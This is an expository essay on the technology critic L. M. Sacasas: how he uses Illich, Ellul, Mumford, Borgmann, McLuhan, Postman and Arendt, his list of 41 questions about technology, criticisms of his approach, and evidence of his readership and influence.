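# L. M. Sacasas and the Tradition of Technology Criticism

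## Sacasas and the critics he draws on

L. M. (Michael) Sacasas is an American essayist who writes about technology and how it affects people's lives. He wrote a blog, The Frailest Thing, for ten years from the summer of 2009, and now writes The Convivial Society, a newsletter on Substack. He is also executive director of the Christian Study Center of Gainesville, a non-denominational institution that runs classes, lectures and reading groups. It is across the street from the University of Florida but independent of it. Sacasas writes about smartphones, social media and AI, drawing mostly on older books, and he keeps returning to Lewis Mumford, Jacques Ellul, Ivan Illich, Marshall McLuhan, Neil Postman and Albert Borgmann. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt is as important to him as any of them, though she wrote less directly about technology.

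In *Ivan Illich*, a December 2020 podcast episode from Hope in Source, Sacasas described his work as "synthesizing and channeling" other thinkers, with nothing original in it. The description is modest, but readers do need to know his sources. Someone who doesn't know what Ellul meant by "technique" will miss a good part of what Sacasas means.

### How he came to the subject

Sacasas took a master's degree in theological studies in 2002 and, according to the Christian Study Center, was later a doctoral candidate at the University of Central Florida, where he studied technology and society with a focus on Arendt. He never finished the dissertation. He had a job throughout and went home after class, and he told Hope in Source that the blog was a way to seek an intellectual community he didn't have. In *About*, he traces the blog's name to a line by Blaise Pascal that calls life "the frailest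 thing in the world". He joined the Study Center around the middle of 2019 to run its teaching programme. *L. M. Sacasas*, a profile by the Christian think tank Cardus, adds that he is writing a first book, *41 Questions*, which shares its name with his list of questions for people to ask about their devices.

Sacasas's interest in technology grew out of a religious question. In *Achieving independence for the sake of mutual interdependence*, an interview with Sam for the newsletter Connective Tissue, he recalled reading *The Way of the (Modern) World* by the sociologist Craig Gay as part of his theological education. If he read it in seminary, he did so well before the smartphone. Gay asked why people so often fail to live by the beliefs they profess. He suggested that economic, political and technological structures train people in habits before any reasoning takes place, and that these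 habits can conflict with their beliefs. A more common answer in religious circles is that people need better information or teaching. If Gay is right, someone who wants to become a certain kind of person also has to think about tools.

Gay led him to Arendt, Ellul and Mumford. *After Virtue*, by the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, then persuaded him of the importance of practices, the regular activities through which people acquire virtues. He turned last to media ecology, the study of media as environments that shape perception and habit, whatever content they carry. McLuhan, Postman and the literary scholar Walter Ong gave him the idea that tools affect what people perceive as well as what they do.

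### Mumford, Ellul and Illich

Mumford (1895–1990) was an American historian of cities and technology. In the two volumes of *The Myth of the Machine* (1967 and 1970), he used the term megamachine for a large organisation of people and equipment that works as a single machine under central control. His main example is the building of the Egyptian pyramids. The king's workforce had ramps and levers but no engines. It had a chain of command, scribes who kept records, and thousands of labourers drilled in narrow tasks. Mumford considered this workforce already a machine in the full sense, with human beings as its parts. He saw the same design in the military bureaucracies of the Cold War.

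On this view, the machine age began several thousand years before the steam engine. Geerts (2017), in *Towards a Qualitative Assessment of Energy Practices*, explains that Illich, quoting Mumford, similarly treated the steam engine as a result of the industrial revolution and not its cause. People first learned to think in terms of efficiency, and into the early nineteenth century men in English prisons walked treadmills to drive machinery.

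Ellul (1912–1994), a historian of law and lay theologian in Bordeaux, dropped the machine from the definition altogether. The central term of *La Technique* (1954), published in English ten years later as *The Technological Society*, is technique, the pursuit of the most efficient method in every area of life. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* quotes his definition, "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency". An advertising campaign, a filing system and a way of supplying an army can all be technique. *Technique and Control*, a study of Ellul's sociology, describes how a technician takes a goal as given, compares the available means by their cost and their odds of success, and picks the most efficient. Custom, moral scruple and feeling have no place in the comparison, so they gradually lose their standing as reasons.

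The New Atlantis essay illustrates this with standardised testing in American schools. A school system introduces tests to find out what pupils have learned. Everyone then concentrates on raising scores, and the question of what education is for is forgotten. Laws, officials, test publishers and scoring systems grow up around the tests, and no teacher or family controls them. Ellul called this last feature autonomy, and critics attacked it more than any other part of his theory. Many reviewers called him a fatalist. He had answered in advance that he was extrapolating, and that things would go as he described only if people failed to pull themselves together. A sociologist's complaint that the thesis is largely true by definition is harder to answer. If every methodical activity counts as technique, it is difficult to imagine an observation that would be evidence against its spread.

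Illich (1926–2002), a Catholic priest turned social critic, explained when technology becomes harmful, which Ellul had not done. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the word "tool" covers schools, hospitals and road networks as well as hammers. A convivial tool increases its users' skill and freedom without making them dependent on it. Almost anyone can learn to use it for their own purposes, and they can also choose not to use it. When Sam asked for an example, Sacasas contrasted a map and compass with GPS. Either will get a driver across town, but using the map builds a skill that the driver keeps, whereas he thinks years of using GPS leave people unable to get around without it.

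Geerts doubts that any tool can fully meet Illich's standard, since every tool makes some uses more likely than others. That seems right, and it makes conviviality a matter of degree.

Illich's other main idea is counterproductivity, which occurs when a tool or institution grows past a certain scale and defeats its own purpose. He described two thresholds, or "watersheds". A technology passes the first when it begins to do better than the older method, as when seeing a doctor first improved a patient's chances. It passes the second when further growth does more harm than good. Medicine is counterproductive, for example, when it makes its own patients ill or less able to look after themselves. Mitcham (2023), in *Postscript*, stresses that Illich distinguished this from diminishing returns, such as a tenth hospital doing less good than the first, and from external costs, such as a hospital's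 waste poisoning a river.

The famous illustration is the car. In *Energy and Equity* (1974), as Geerts recounts, Illich added up the hours an average American gave to his car each year: driving it, sitting in traffic, parking it, and earning the money for instalments, petrol, tolls, insurance and fines. He got 1,600 hours for about 7,500 miles. Divide one by the other and the car moves at a little under five miles an hour, a brisk walk. The result depends heavily on what goes into the sum, and Geerts concedes that there is no objective way to decide. (Does the extra money for a stylish car count as time spent travelling?)

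But Illich had a second argument that doesn't depend on the arithmetic. He argued that motor traffic spreads cities out and puts highways across direct walking routes, until people need vehicles for trips they once made on foot. He called this a radical monopoly, meaning that one way of meeting a need dominates, whichever company profits from it.

Illich acknowledged a debt to Ellul for the idea of thresholds. In November 1993 he travelled to Bordeaux to pay homage to Ellul. Mitcham quotes his tribute, in which Illich said that the concept of technique, which he discovered in the 1960s, had enabled him to identify the point at which schooling, transport or medicine absorbs the people it serves. Ellul also drew on Illich, citing *Tools for Conviviality* with approval in *Le Système technicien* (1977). Mitcham describes both men as Christian anarchists, Ellul a Protestant and Illich a Catholic.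 Ellul looked for technology's damage in social relations and put his hope in faith. Illich looked for it in the body and the senses, and put his hope in friendship, self-restraint and shared meals. In later life Illich came to think that systems were displacing tools.

In the newsletter's name, "convivial" comes from Illich's title and "society" from Ellul's *The Technological Society*. Sacasas told Sam that he meant the convivial society as the opposite of the technological one. He also told Hope in Source that an email newsletter is a rather convivial tool, because readers can delete it, save it or unsubscribe, and the writer need not keep repeating himself to catch people as they scroll past.

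### McLuhan, Postman and Borgmann

McLuhan (1911–1980), a Canadian literary scholar, wrote in *Understanding Media* (1964) that "the medium is the message". He meant that a medium changes the scale, pace and pattern of human affairs, and that this matters more than anything the medium carries. His clearest example is the railway, which produced new kinds of cities, work and leisure whatever freight it carried. Electric light is a purer example, because it has no content in the usual sense but still changed what people could do at night. Sacasas relies heavily on this claim because it lets a critic ask about the effects of a social network without first settling whether the posts on it are true or kind. McLuhan could sound like a determinist, but Sacasas headed his old blog with a remark by McLuhan to the effect that nothing is inevitable so long as people are willing to contemplate what is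 happening.

Postman (1931–2003), who taught media ecology at New York University, turned this into a history with a moral lesson. A 1992 Kirkus review of his *Technopoly* sets out the three stages. In a tool-using culture, tools need not disturb what people believe. In a technocracy, which took hold in the industrial nineteenth century, they begin to attack the culture. In a technopoly, the culture looks to technology for its authority and purposes. Postman's definition, reproduced in teaching notes from Rollins College, includes the phrase "the sovereignty of technique and technology", in which the word "technique" reflects his reading of Jacques Ellul.

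One of Postman's examples is the school mark, which he traces to William Farish, a Cambridge tutor who in 1792 proposed putting numbers on students' work. Once people are used to the numbers, they find it natural to think that a mind contains a measurable quantity of something, and they stop noticing that the idea came from a tool. McCay (2021), in *This Is Technopoly*, quotes the principle behind this, that technological change is ecological: "One significant change generates total change." The printing press, for example, changed Europe as a whole rather than just adding a press to it.

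Borgmann (1937–2023) was a German-born philosopher who spent five decades at the University of Montana. Global Player's *41 Questions For The Technologies We Use, and That Use Us* lists his *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984) among the books Sacasas recommended on the journalist Ezra Klein's podcast, alongside *Tools for Conviviality* and Arendt's *The Human Condition*. Borgmann's device paradigm is the pattern in which devices deliver a good on demand while hiding the work and skill that once produced it. For example, a household with a fireplace had to chop wood and tend the fire, and the family gathered where it was warm, whereas central heating supplies only the warmth.

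Borgmann thought the device paradigm displaces focal practices, which are skilled, regular activities, such as cooking a shared meal, that gather people and give life a centre. (*Focus* is Latin for hearth.) He did not oppose modern comforts in general. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)* reports that he distinguished bad burdens, such as dying of cholera, from good ones, such as the effort of making dinner for friends. He wanted to limit the device paradigm, but thought abolishing it was neither possible nor desirable.

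One objection is that many devices bring people together. Geerts cites the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who gave the telephone as an example. Borgmann conceded this but replied that disengaging technologies are far more common than engaging ones, which may be true but would be very hard to measure.

### How much choice is left

In *From Tech Critique to Ways of Living*, published in The New Atlantis, the literary scholar Alan Jacobs calls the common ground among these critics the Standard Critique of Technology, and finds it in Illich, Borgmann, Postman and the physicist Ursula Franklin. In his summary, powerful technologies come to dominate the people they ought to serve, and since human beings will always use tools, the right response is to choose ones that fit good human ends. None of Sacasas's six critics thinks a technology is neutral until somebody uses it well or badly. They worry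 more about what people get used to when everything works than about accidents and abuses. Scale matters most to Mumford and Illich, but Borgmann too objects to a life full of devices rather than to any one device.

In *Words for Conviviality*, Bilbro (2024) pairs Illich's convivial tools with Borgmann's focal practices. He contrasts playing the violin with streaming music and points out that a violin is a very sophisticated instrument, so the preference for such tools and practices is not simply a preference for old things over new.

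These critics disagree about how free people are to change a technological society. In his sociology, Ellul gave the individual almost no influence on society at large. His theological books are more hopeful, and he complained that nobody read the two together. Borgmann rejected determinism outright and accused Ellul of using technology "to explain everything" while leaving technology itself unexplained. Mumford ended *The Myth of the Machine* with the thought that the prison gates will open as soon as people decide to walk out. Illich took a position between these extremes. He thought a society can choose its limits, but that once a radical monopoly is in place, one person's choice has little effect, because someone who sells his car still lives in a city laid out for drivers.

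Illich wanted communities to set political limits on things like energy use per head. Ellul had served on the Bordeaux city council for less than a year and left convinced that political action could not change society. His nearest thing to a remedy was an "ethics of nonpower", in which people agree not to do everything they are able to do. Postman looked to schools and to stubborn individuals. Borgmann began with the household, then argued for public support for playing fields, festivals and, more controversially, religious celebrations. He thought Illich's programme would not be enough, because people could lead thoroughly distracted lives even with convivial tools.

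Sacasas leans towards making decisions about technology as a community. In the interview with Sam, his model is the Amish, who decide together which tools to allow because they see a community as an ecosystem, where a new species can change everything. Postman makes the same ecological argument, which the Amish apply as a religious community. Sacasas admits that most people have no such community, and that a household on its own can do only a few things.

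Jacobs thinks the Standard Critique is correct but has had no success in slowing the technologies it describes, partly because it appears in books that few people read. Readers raise a similar problem when they ask Sacasas what they should do. He told Sam that he sympathises with the question but has come to accept leaving it unanswered, because he thinks the rush to an answer is part of the problem.

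## How his essays use the older critics

### Quotation and comment

Many of Sacasas's posts consist largely of quotations. On his old blog, The Frailest Thing, he ran a series of long passages from what he called the "tech-critical canon", adding a little of his own. One post, *Destructive Scale*, is mostly three quotations from Illich's *Tools for Conviviality*, with a few sentences by Sacasas on why scale matters. Another gives two paragraphs by Mumford without comment.

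He says slightly more about a passage from late in *The Technological Society*, where Ellul predicted that separate techniques for managing people would converge on the individual. In 1954 these techniques didn't yet fit together, and Ellul thought a "new technique of organization" would have to join them. Sacasas proposes reading this "prophetically", with digital technology as the new technique and the smartphone as perhaps "the symbol of technical convergence", the place where political, economic and psychological methods all reach the same person. The reading is good but risky, because a reader who remembers only the smartphone will be examining one technique in isolation, and Ellul says in the same passage that nobody can judge what is happening to human beings that way. Sacasas guards against this only by calling the smartphone a "symbol".

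Other pieces are less structured, and some newsletters are loosely ordered fragments. He opened *The Human-Built World Is Not Built For Humans*, an issue of The Convivial Society, by admitting that the essay he had been working on hadn't come together. In another issue, *The Myth of the Machine* (2022), he calls his writing "thinking out loud" and invites readers to tell him whether there is anything in it.

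Sacasas told Sam that one of the best compliments he can get is to hear that someone read about Ellul, Arendt or Simone Weil (a French philosopher and activist who died in 1943) in his work, then bought the book and read it. "Mission accomplished," he said. If he wants people to read these writers, it makes sense to quote them at length. But he still chooses the passages, and his short comments can alter their meaning.

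### What he changes

Sacasas changes Ellul's idea only slightly. In *The Myth of the Machine*, he explains technique as "the imperative to optimize all areas of human experience for efficiency". Ellul had written of a "totality of methods", whose efficiency, in the fuller wording given in Plough's *Jacques Ellul Prophet of the Tech Age*, is relative to "a given stage of development". Sacasas's version is easier to grasp and a little more hopeful, since a person might refuse an imperative more easily than a totality of methods that surrounds them. It keeps Ellul's main point, that means crowd out any discussion of ends.

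*Life Cannot Be Delegated* (2024) takes its title from a sentence in Mumford's 1964 article "Authoritarian and Democratic Technics", but Sacasas uses the sentence differently. Mumford was urging people who wanted to preserve democratic institutions to challenge an authoritarian technological system. Sacasas asks what "life" and "delegated" mean. He takes "life" to mean a full life, which needs a person's whole involvement, and concludes that people should be especially careful about delegating the ways they express care, build skill, make moral judgements or take responsibility. Much of this happens in ordinary chores, so he quotes the poet Gary Snyder on getting children into the car pool.

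Sacasas then uses Illich's thresholds to ask how much delegation is too much. He writes that the answer will "vary person to person", so he prefers questions to prescriptions. Illich's thresholds didn't vary from person to person. When traffic begins to waste more time than it saves, it does so for a whole city, including the people who walk. In a passage that Sacasas copied out for the canon series, Illich says a convivial society can come about only through a "political process", in which people make temporary agreements to limit particular means and keep adjusting them. Sacasas has turned a public limit into a matter of personal judgement, although he adds that people should reach their judgements "in conversation with each other".

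This may be partly a matter of temperament. Sacasas described himself to Sam as "a temperate and moderate person" who is drawn to much more radical thinkers. When he quoted Illich on the sacrifices justice would require, including the renunciation of "unlimited progeny, affluence, and power", he said he couldn't endorse the passage without reservation, but he didn't say what his reservations were.

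Sacasas takes one of Arendt's illustrations literally. When someone at a conference asked him to name an ideal technology, he answered, "Well, the table." In *The Human Condition*, Arendt uses a table as an image for the common world, which both joins and separates people, as a table does those sitting around it. Sacasas keeps that idea but means an actual table, and he adds conversation and feasting, which sound more like the late Illich on hospitality. He had already brought the two writers together in *Common Worlds, Common Sense, and the Digital Realm*, a Convivial Society essay on Arendt that opens with Illich listing "threshold, table, patience, listening".

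### Mumford, Borgmann and Postman

Mumford's 1964 article also supplies the main idea of *The Tech Backlash We Really Need* (Sacasas, 2018), an essay in The New Atlantis about the anger at Facebook after a political consulting firm, Cambridge Analytica, harvested data from more than 87 million users. Mumford had described modern technology as a "magnificent bribe". Everyone may have food, transport, entertainment and medical care in abundance, provided they accept everything the system supplies and ask for nothing else. Sacasas thinks this explains why such backlashes achieve little. In a survey of 1,000 Americans, nine percent said they had deleted their Facebook accounts, but nobody asked them when or why, and other figures suggested that American use was rising.

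Those numbers fit the bribe, but they may also reflect a lack of choice. Sacasas cites the media scholar Siva Vaidhyanathan, who pointed out that many people in developing countries had no other way onto the internet. Their situation is closer to Illich's radical monopoly than to a bribe, since they could hardly refuse. Sacasas has a better argument that doesn't depend on user figures. Even if Facebook fairly settled every complaint about privacy and targeted advertising, people would still have to ask what kind of public discussion the platform encourages, which hardly anyone in Congress was asking.

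Sacasas explains Borgmann's ideas in more detail. In a post on The Frailest Thing, he responds to three articles by the law professor Tim Wu, who had contrasted "demanding" technologies, which take time to master, with convenient ones. Wu thought people have a biological need for challenge. Sacasas replies that Borgmann had drawn much the same distinction decades earlier and went further, noting that a wood stove involves the body and gives each member of a family a job. Sacasas suggests that someone who tends a stove or plays the piano is better called a "practitioner" than a "user".

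Sacasas is careful to keep Borgmann's acceptance of modern comforts. But he doesn't take up Borgmann's call, in *The Moral Complexion of Consumption*, for research into how far effortless consumption actually shapes people's lives.

Sacasas used Borgmann's work more politically in *What Do Human Beings Need?* (2020), an essay in The Convivial Society. Borgmann distinguished a society that gives everyone equal legal rights from one that also gives them the means to use those rights, and held that even the second may fall short of a good society. Sacasas gave the example of a robot built to keep lonely old people company. Equal rights would allow all of them to buy one, and a fairer society would ensure they could all afford it, but neither arrangement would be as good as a family or community in which the old have a place and are of use to others.

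On this evidence, Mumford and Postman are less important to his work than Illich, Ellul, McLuhan and Arendt. Sacasas told Sam that Mumford is very important to him, but he mostly uses one of Mumford's articles. His *Myth of the Machine* borrows Mumford's title, but he explains in a footnote that he is using the phrase independently of Mumford's argument. He mentions Postman in his account of his education, but none of these essays relies on a book by Postman. Borgmann is harder to rank, because Sacasas explains him more fully than McLuhan on the blog but relies more on Illich and Arendt in the newsletter.

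### The 41 questions

In his best-known piece, Sacasas doesn't name most of the older critics he draws on. In November 2014, the technology writer Om Malik had complained that people in the industry didn't understand the moral side of their work, and said it was time to add a moral dimension to products. Sacasas replied that products already had one, adapting the political theorist Langdon Winner's question of whether artifacts have politics.

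The original post, *Do Artifacts Have Ethics?*, starts with the common view that only the use of a hammer matters, since it can build a house or break a skull. Sacasas asks what else changes when someone picks it up, such as what they notice and how they feel. He then lists 41 questions, which he reprinted in The Convivial Society's *The Questions Concerning Technology*. The first is "What sort of person will the use of this technology make of me?" Later questions cover habits, time and place, what other people and the earth had to give up, and whether the user can be held responsible for the results.

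Phone navigation is a good test case because Sacasas has written about it. He doesn't name a critic alongside any individual question, so the following pairings of questions with critics are interpretation.

Question 10 is about what the technology will encourage its user to ignore. A driver following spoken directions can ignore landmarks and the layout of the city. This is true whether the directions are good or bad, which recalls McLuhan. Question 8, about the practices a technology displaces, is close to Borgmann, since a driver with a phone can arrive without planning a route or asking a stranger. Question 18, "Can I imagine living without this technology?", reflects Illich's worry about dependence. Question 30 is about the assumptions a technology quietly encourages. One assumption here is that the best route is the fastest, which is a small example of what Ellul called technique. Question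 34 is about which systems the user depends on and whether they are just. For GPS, these include satellites operated by the American military, an arrangement similar to those Mumford described.

Some of the questions do not come from these critics. Question 37, about what the world would be like if everyone used the technology as the reader does, is closer to Immanuel Kant's test of whether a person could will that everybody act the same way. For navigation apps, one answer is that through traffic would fill quiet side streets.

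In another post on The Frailest Thing, Sacasas does name his sources. McLuhan proposed asking of any new thing what it enhances, what it revives, what it makes obsolete and what it turns into when pushed to the limit. Following Borgmann, Sacasas applies the question about obsolescence to human effort as well as to older tools. He asks whether the lost effort was essential to the goal. Someone who pays another person to do their charitable acts, for example, has lost something essential. For GPS, he separates the explicit goal of getting from one place to another from an implicit effect on the driver's experience of place. By his test, drivers don't need to find their own way in order to arrive, though they may need to if they are to know the place.

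Sacasas contrasted GPS with a map and compass to give Sam an example of Illich's distinction. He also argued that each use of GPS feels like a gain in power, while the loss of skill becomes noticeable only after many uses. This is plausible, but he bases it on conversations with people who have never known life without GPS, and on their jokes about getting lost in their own towns. The example also narrows Illich's idea. Almost anyone can use GPS for their own purposes and switch it off, so it meets several of Illich's criteria for a convivial tool and fails mainly on skill and dependence.

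Sacasas's list has precedents. In *78 Reasonable Questions to Ask About Technology*, Mills had already asked what a technology "allows us to ignore", in nearly the same terms, and whether people can take "personal, or communal, responsibility" for its effects. Sacasas's first-person pronouns, however, are all singular. Thirty of his 41 questions contain "I", "me", "my" or "myself", and none contains "we" or "us".

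Ellul would have objected to the 41 questions. In a 1983 essay that Sacasas quotes at length in the canon series, Ellul says the ethical problem concerns the whole technical system, never a single object, and that particular choices "no longer have much significance". Borgmann similarly warns, in passages Sacasas collected in *Technology and the Inadequacy of Values Talk*, that asking which values a technology should serve leaves the pattern of technology itself unquestioned. But he also recommends such discussions "as a matter of prudence and pedagogy", because people need a familiar place to start, and this is probably the best defence of the 41 questions.

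### Deciding together

Sacasas says the Amish ask these questions as a community. He told Sam that they are protecting a form of communal life, not opposing technology or trying to preserve the nineteenth century. In his account, they can do this because they have a setting for moral discussion, some communal authority and general commitment to the project.

Ems's fieldwork supports the outline. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, she concluded after three years of study that the real question is what people must give up to use a technology. Her article shows advertisements for Amish-friendly products, including a "black-box phone". In Publishers Weekly's *Touring the Tech-Adjacent World of the Amish*, she adds, however, that rigid gender roles and a lack of diversity make it hard for others to adopt the Amish approach wholesale. Sacasas mentions communal authority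 as an advantage but says little about whom it burdens.

Sacasas is interested in communities but is not an enthusiast for political economy, the study of who owns and profits from technology. In The Frailest Thing's *Political Economy or Ethics of Technology?* (2018), he answers a conference remark by the critic Evgeny Morozov, who reportedly said that debates about ethics now distracted from political economy. Sacasas calls this a false choice. He argues that people should support a policy only if it is right or just, so anyone who argues about policy is already arguing about ethics. In The Frailest Thing's *In Defense of Technology Ethics, Properly Understood*, he grants that companies use ethics as public relations, and says the answer is "to move on all fronts".

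Morozov could accept most of that. Their main disagreement is in *Destructive Scale*, where Sacasas calls the focus on political economy "often myopic". He relies on Illich's claim that once an enterprise grows large enough to threaten society, it no longer matters whether individuals, corporations or the state own it. Illich is partly right, since a motorway cuts off walkers whether it is publicly or privately owned. But ownership also helps to explain why things grow. A company funded by advertising has a strong reason to seek more users and more of their time, and a critic who wants to keep it below the size at which it threatens society will need to understand that reason.

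### Jacobs's objection

Jacobs's complaint that the Standard Critique is right but has had little effect applies to Sacasas as the critique's heir. In The New Atlantis, Jacobs says he has used the critique himself to argue for leaving the big social media platforms for the open web, and that the number of people even willing to follow the reasoning is "vanishingly small". He attributes this only partly to the small readership for such books. He also thinks most people choose whatever saves mental effort without cutting them off from their peers, and that the critique offers no solution to this. Another of his complaints is that it describes human flourishing only vaguely.

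Jacobs looks for a fuller picture in Daoism, through the Hong Kong-born philosopher Yuk Hui. One verse of the *Tao Te Ching* describes a village that has labour-saving tools, boats and weapons but leaves them unused because people are content without them. The village is attractive, but the verse doesn't explain how its people became content. Jacobs says a society would need sages to make such a life compelling, and he defers the question of how to form them.

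Sacasas's remark to Sam that he wants to "slow down our thinking" works as a reply to Jacobs's essay, though he wasn't answering Jacobs and the essay doesn't discuss him. Sacasas thinks that treating the world as a set of problems to solve is part of the technological outlook, so a critic who hurried to supply a solution would be repeating the mistake. He would rather people began by receiving the world as a gift. In his defence of technology ethics, he also suggests that the best work now may be educating and building for coming generations.

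This is a fair answer to anyone who faults him for having no programme. A critic can be right about a problem without knowing how to fix it. If the work takes generations, forty years of failure don't settle whether it will succeed, though they don't count in its favour either. The 41 questions have had a small effect of the right kind, as a few developers told him they had printed them and put them up at work.

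But Jacobs is complaining about results, and the answer doesn't fully meet that complaint. Slower thinking helps people who already read the newsletter, and those who go on to buy a book by Ellul are buying one that Jacobs says hardly anyone reads. Peers also remain a problem, because someone who works through all 41 questions and gives up a smartphone still has friends who arrange everything on theirs. Sacasas sees this, which is why he talks about the Amish, but he doesn't explain how other people might build communities like that.

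Sacasas is better able to answer the complaint about flourishing. He partly describes it through the table and the household with a place for the old. Weil went further in her 1943 report on rebuilding France, which lists fourteen needs of the soul and then discusses the need for roots at length. In *What Do Human Beings Need?*, Sacasas recommends a similar inquiry for the present, but he doesn't assess her list or offer his own.

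## Who reads him and what his influence amounts to

Jacobs complained that hardly anyone reads the books in which the Standard Critique appears. Sacasas sends it out free by email, and by the summer of 2024 he had over 34,000 subscribers, according to *The Convivial Society*, a web page that reproduces the newsletter's description of itself. That is a large mailing list for essays about Ivan Illich, but the figure doesn't show how many subscribers read them, or whether any think or act differently as a result.

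### Subscribers and responses

The subscriber count is more than two years old and doesn't show how many people read him. It includes people who signed up after hearing him on a podcast and never opened an email, and it misses people who read the essays on the web. The newsletter directory Reletter has a more recent entry for *The Convivial Society*, from the spring of 2026, but shows subscriber numbers only to paying customers. The entry lists 192 issues and a rank of 104th in a Substack chart that it doesn't name.

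The number of paying subscribers would be more informative. Sacasas runs the newsletter on what he calls a patronage model, with no paywall. In 2024 a subscription cost $45 a year, but nearly everything he wrote went to everyone, so a paying reader was mostly supporting the writer. Patrons have also had to be patient, since the 2024 description promised two or three issues a month, but the essay he published on 22 June 2026 was only the fifth in that year's volume. In *Do Not Resign From Life*, the third essay in that volume, Sacasas admitted that the gaps had been longer than he'd hoped and compared writing to going back to the gym.

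Reaction counts are more recent. Among the four latest posts in Reletter's entry, "Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage" had the most reactions, at 357. The title refers to the way companies make adopting a technology look unavoidable. An essay on language had the fewest, at 158, though it was also the newest. The highest count is about one reaction for every 95 people on the 2024 list, but most people who read an email never press a button, so the rate is a poor measure of how many read the post.

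The June essay, *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, got 226 reactions within about a day. This suggests that his readers respond most to AI, although four or five posts are a small sample. By comparison, a long passage from *Tools for Conviviality* that Sacasas posted without comment in September 2026 got 65 likes and two replies in a week.

He seems to have made less impression on programmers. Different people submitted *Your AI Is Not a Tool* and *AI Is Not Conscious, But It Is Becoming Our Unconscious* to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with software developers. A mirror of the site recorded no comments on either essay and one point for each, the score every submission starts with. The mirror may have copied the pages before anybody had time to vote, but neither essay was an immediate success there.

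The comments under *Your AI Is Not a Tool* are more useful than the counters because they show how readers responded to the argument. One wrote that the essay was making them reconsider their view of AI as a tool. A longtime reader agreed with most of it but planned to keep calling AI a tool, because a tool doesn't pretend to be anyone's friend. Another, who works on financial markets, followed Sacasas's links to a letter by the philosopher Antón Barba-Kay and a talk by Illich, then questioned whether the focus on individual experience was "part of the trap". Under *Do Not Resign From Life*, a commenter called his account of human experience "oddly defeatist and one-dimensional".

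Sacasas has readers who follow up his sources and argue with him. But they are a small, self-selected group, and people who found an essay dull probably left without commenting.

Some readers supply Sacasas with material. When he tried out the argument of *Your AI Is Not a Tool* in a short post, someone at a company of 600,000 people replied, describing what AI was doing to colleagues' judgement. He quoted the reply in the finished essay.

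### Where he publishes and who interviews him

Many of the publications that carry Sacasas's work are Christian or conservative. The New Atlantis, which ran four of his essays between spring 2018 and winter 2020, began at the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank in Washington, though the journal is not religious. In one of the essays he argued that strengthening the social fabric would not fix a platform that was weakening it, and in another that social media combine the worst features of earlier eras of communication.

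His biography at the Trinity Forum, a Christian organisation that hosts public conversations, names two other magazines, *Comment* and *Plough*, though the Forum may have picked them because its own members would know them. *Comment* belongs to Cardus. *Plough* belongs to the Bruderhof, a Christian community that holds its property in common, and had him on its podcast in 2023. In 2026 he wrote "AI as a Christian Heresy" for *Comment* and an essay on beauty, wonder and faith for *Inkwell*. Mars Hill Audio, a Christian audio journal, released a 21-minute interview about Illich in November 2021, with the full version for members only.

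None of this is surprising for someone who runs a Christian study centre and came to technology through theology. But it does mean that a good part of his audience probably already agreed with him about human limits, and it is easier to persuade a Christian reader than a software company that the world is a gift.

Sacasas has reached other audiences mainly through the 41 questions. Chartable, a podcast directory, dates the newsletter's version of the list to 5 June 2021. On 3 August, the journalist Ezra Klein devoted an episode of his New York Times podcast to the list, which had by then been on the old blog for more than six years. A selection of the questions also appeared in *41 Questions We Should Ask Ourselves About the Technology We Use*, a post on the general-interest blog kottke.org.

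In his description of the episode, Klein wrote that most criticism of technology weighs whether a thing is good or bad. He gave the example of Google Maps, which keeps people from getting lost but is also wiping out their sense of direction. An older tradition asks how technologies change the people who use them. Klein added his own question about what those people want and whether they even know. He called Sacasas's way of connecting past thinkers to present concerns "revelatory" and invited him to talk through some of the 41 questions.

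The conversation covered much more than the list. The episode notes mention eight works, six of them by Sacasas, including essays on Zoom fatigue and on silence. He recommended books by Illich, Arendt and Borgmann but none of his own.

Klein's invitation shows that a well-known journalist thought Sacasas was worth an hour, but not what listeners did afterward. The recommendations matter because they gave listeners the names of Illich and Arendt, while someone who finds the list on a blog gets the questions without learning where they came from. Sacasas wants to send people to those writers, but the most widely shared thing he has written does this surprisingly badly.

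Two other signs of a wider reputation are harder to assess. The Trinity Forum reports that Vox, a secular and broadly liberal news site, put Sacasas on its annual Future Perfect 50 list in 2024. In October 2020 he talked about Illich with Jerry Brown, the former Democratic governor of California, and Brown's website lists the conversation as *Remembering Illich*. Brown had trained to be a Jesuit and had known Illich personally, so he was already familiar with the subject. But the conversation does show that interest in Illich crosses party lines, and that Illich's friends will discuss him with Sacasas.

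### What people credit him with

On the front page of his old blog, Sacasas quotes endorsements from two well-known writers on technology. Nicholas Carr, the author of *The Shallows*, calls him "one of the most penetrating and stimulating critics of digital technology". The philosopher Evan Selinger, of the Rochester Institute of Technology, says he established himself as "the public philosopher of technology".

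Carr was recommending an e-book of the best posts from the blog. The newsletter's own description, reproduced in Newsletterly's *The Convivial Society*, reuses Carr's first sentence under the heading "Don't Take My Word For It". Both men know the field well enough to judge, but they are also allies, and Sacasas recommends Selinger's work on obscurity in a footnote to *Your AI Is Not a Tool*. Their praise is good evidence that other critics of technology respect him, but it can't show whether he has persuaded anyone who initially disagreed with him. Christopher Hobson's podcast introduction of him as "a leading voice" on the consequences of technologies has the same limitation, since hosts tend to speak well of their guests.

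A reader who names something specific is better evidence of influence. Sam Pressler, who interviewed Sacasas for Connective Tissue, wrote that no newsletter on Substack had shaped his thinking more or directed him to more sources. Pressler called himself a "fanboy", so his praise calls for some caution, but he gave two examples. The essay on manufactured inevitability had helped him make sense of his own experience with AI. A post called "Amulets Against the Spirits of the Age" had introduced him to a line from Simone Weil that he had returned to often in the previous year. In it, she calls the present the best time to be born because people have lost everything.

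Weil comes up twice more. The reader who works on financial markets thanked Sacasas for introducing them to her, and a comment accompanying Solidarity Hall's *Getting Ivan Illich Straight* borrows one of her "amulets" and credits his Substack as the source. Three cases are too few to measure anything, and they fulfill only half of the hope he described to Pressler, since none of them mentions buying a book.

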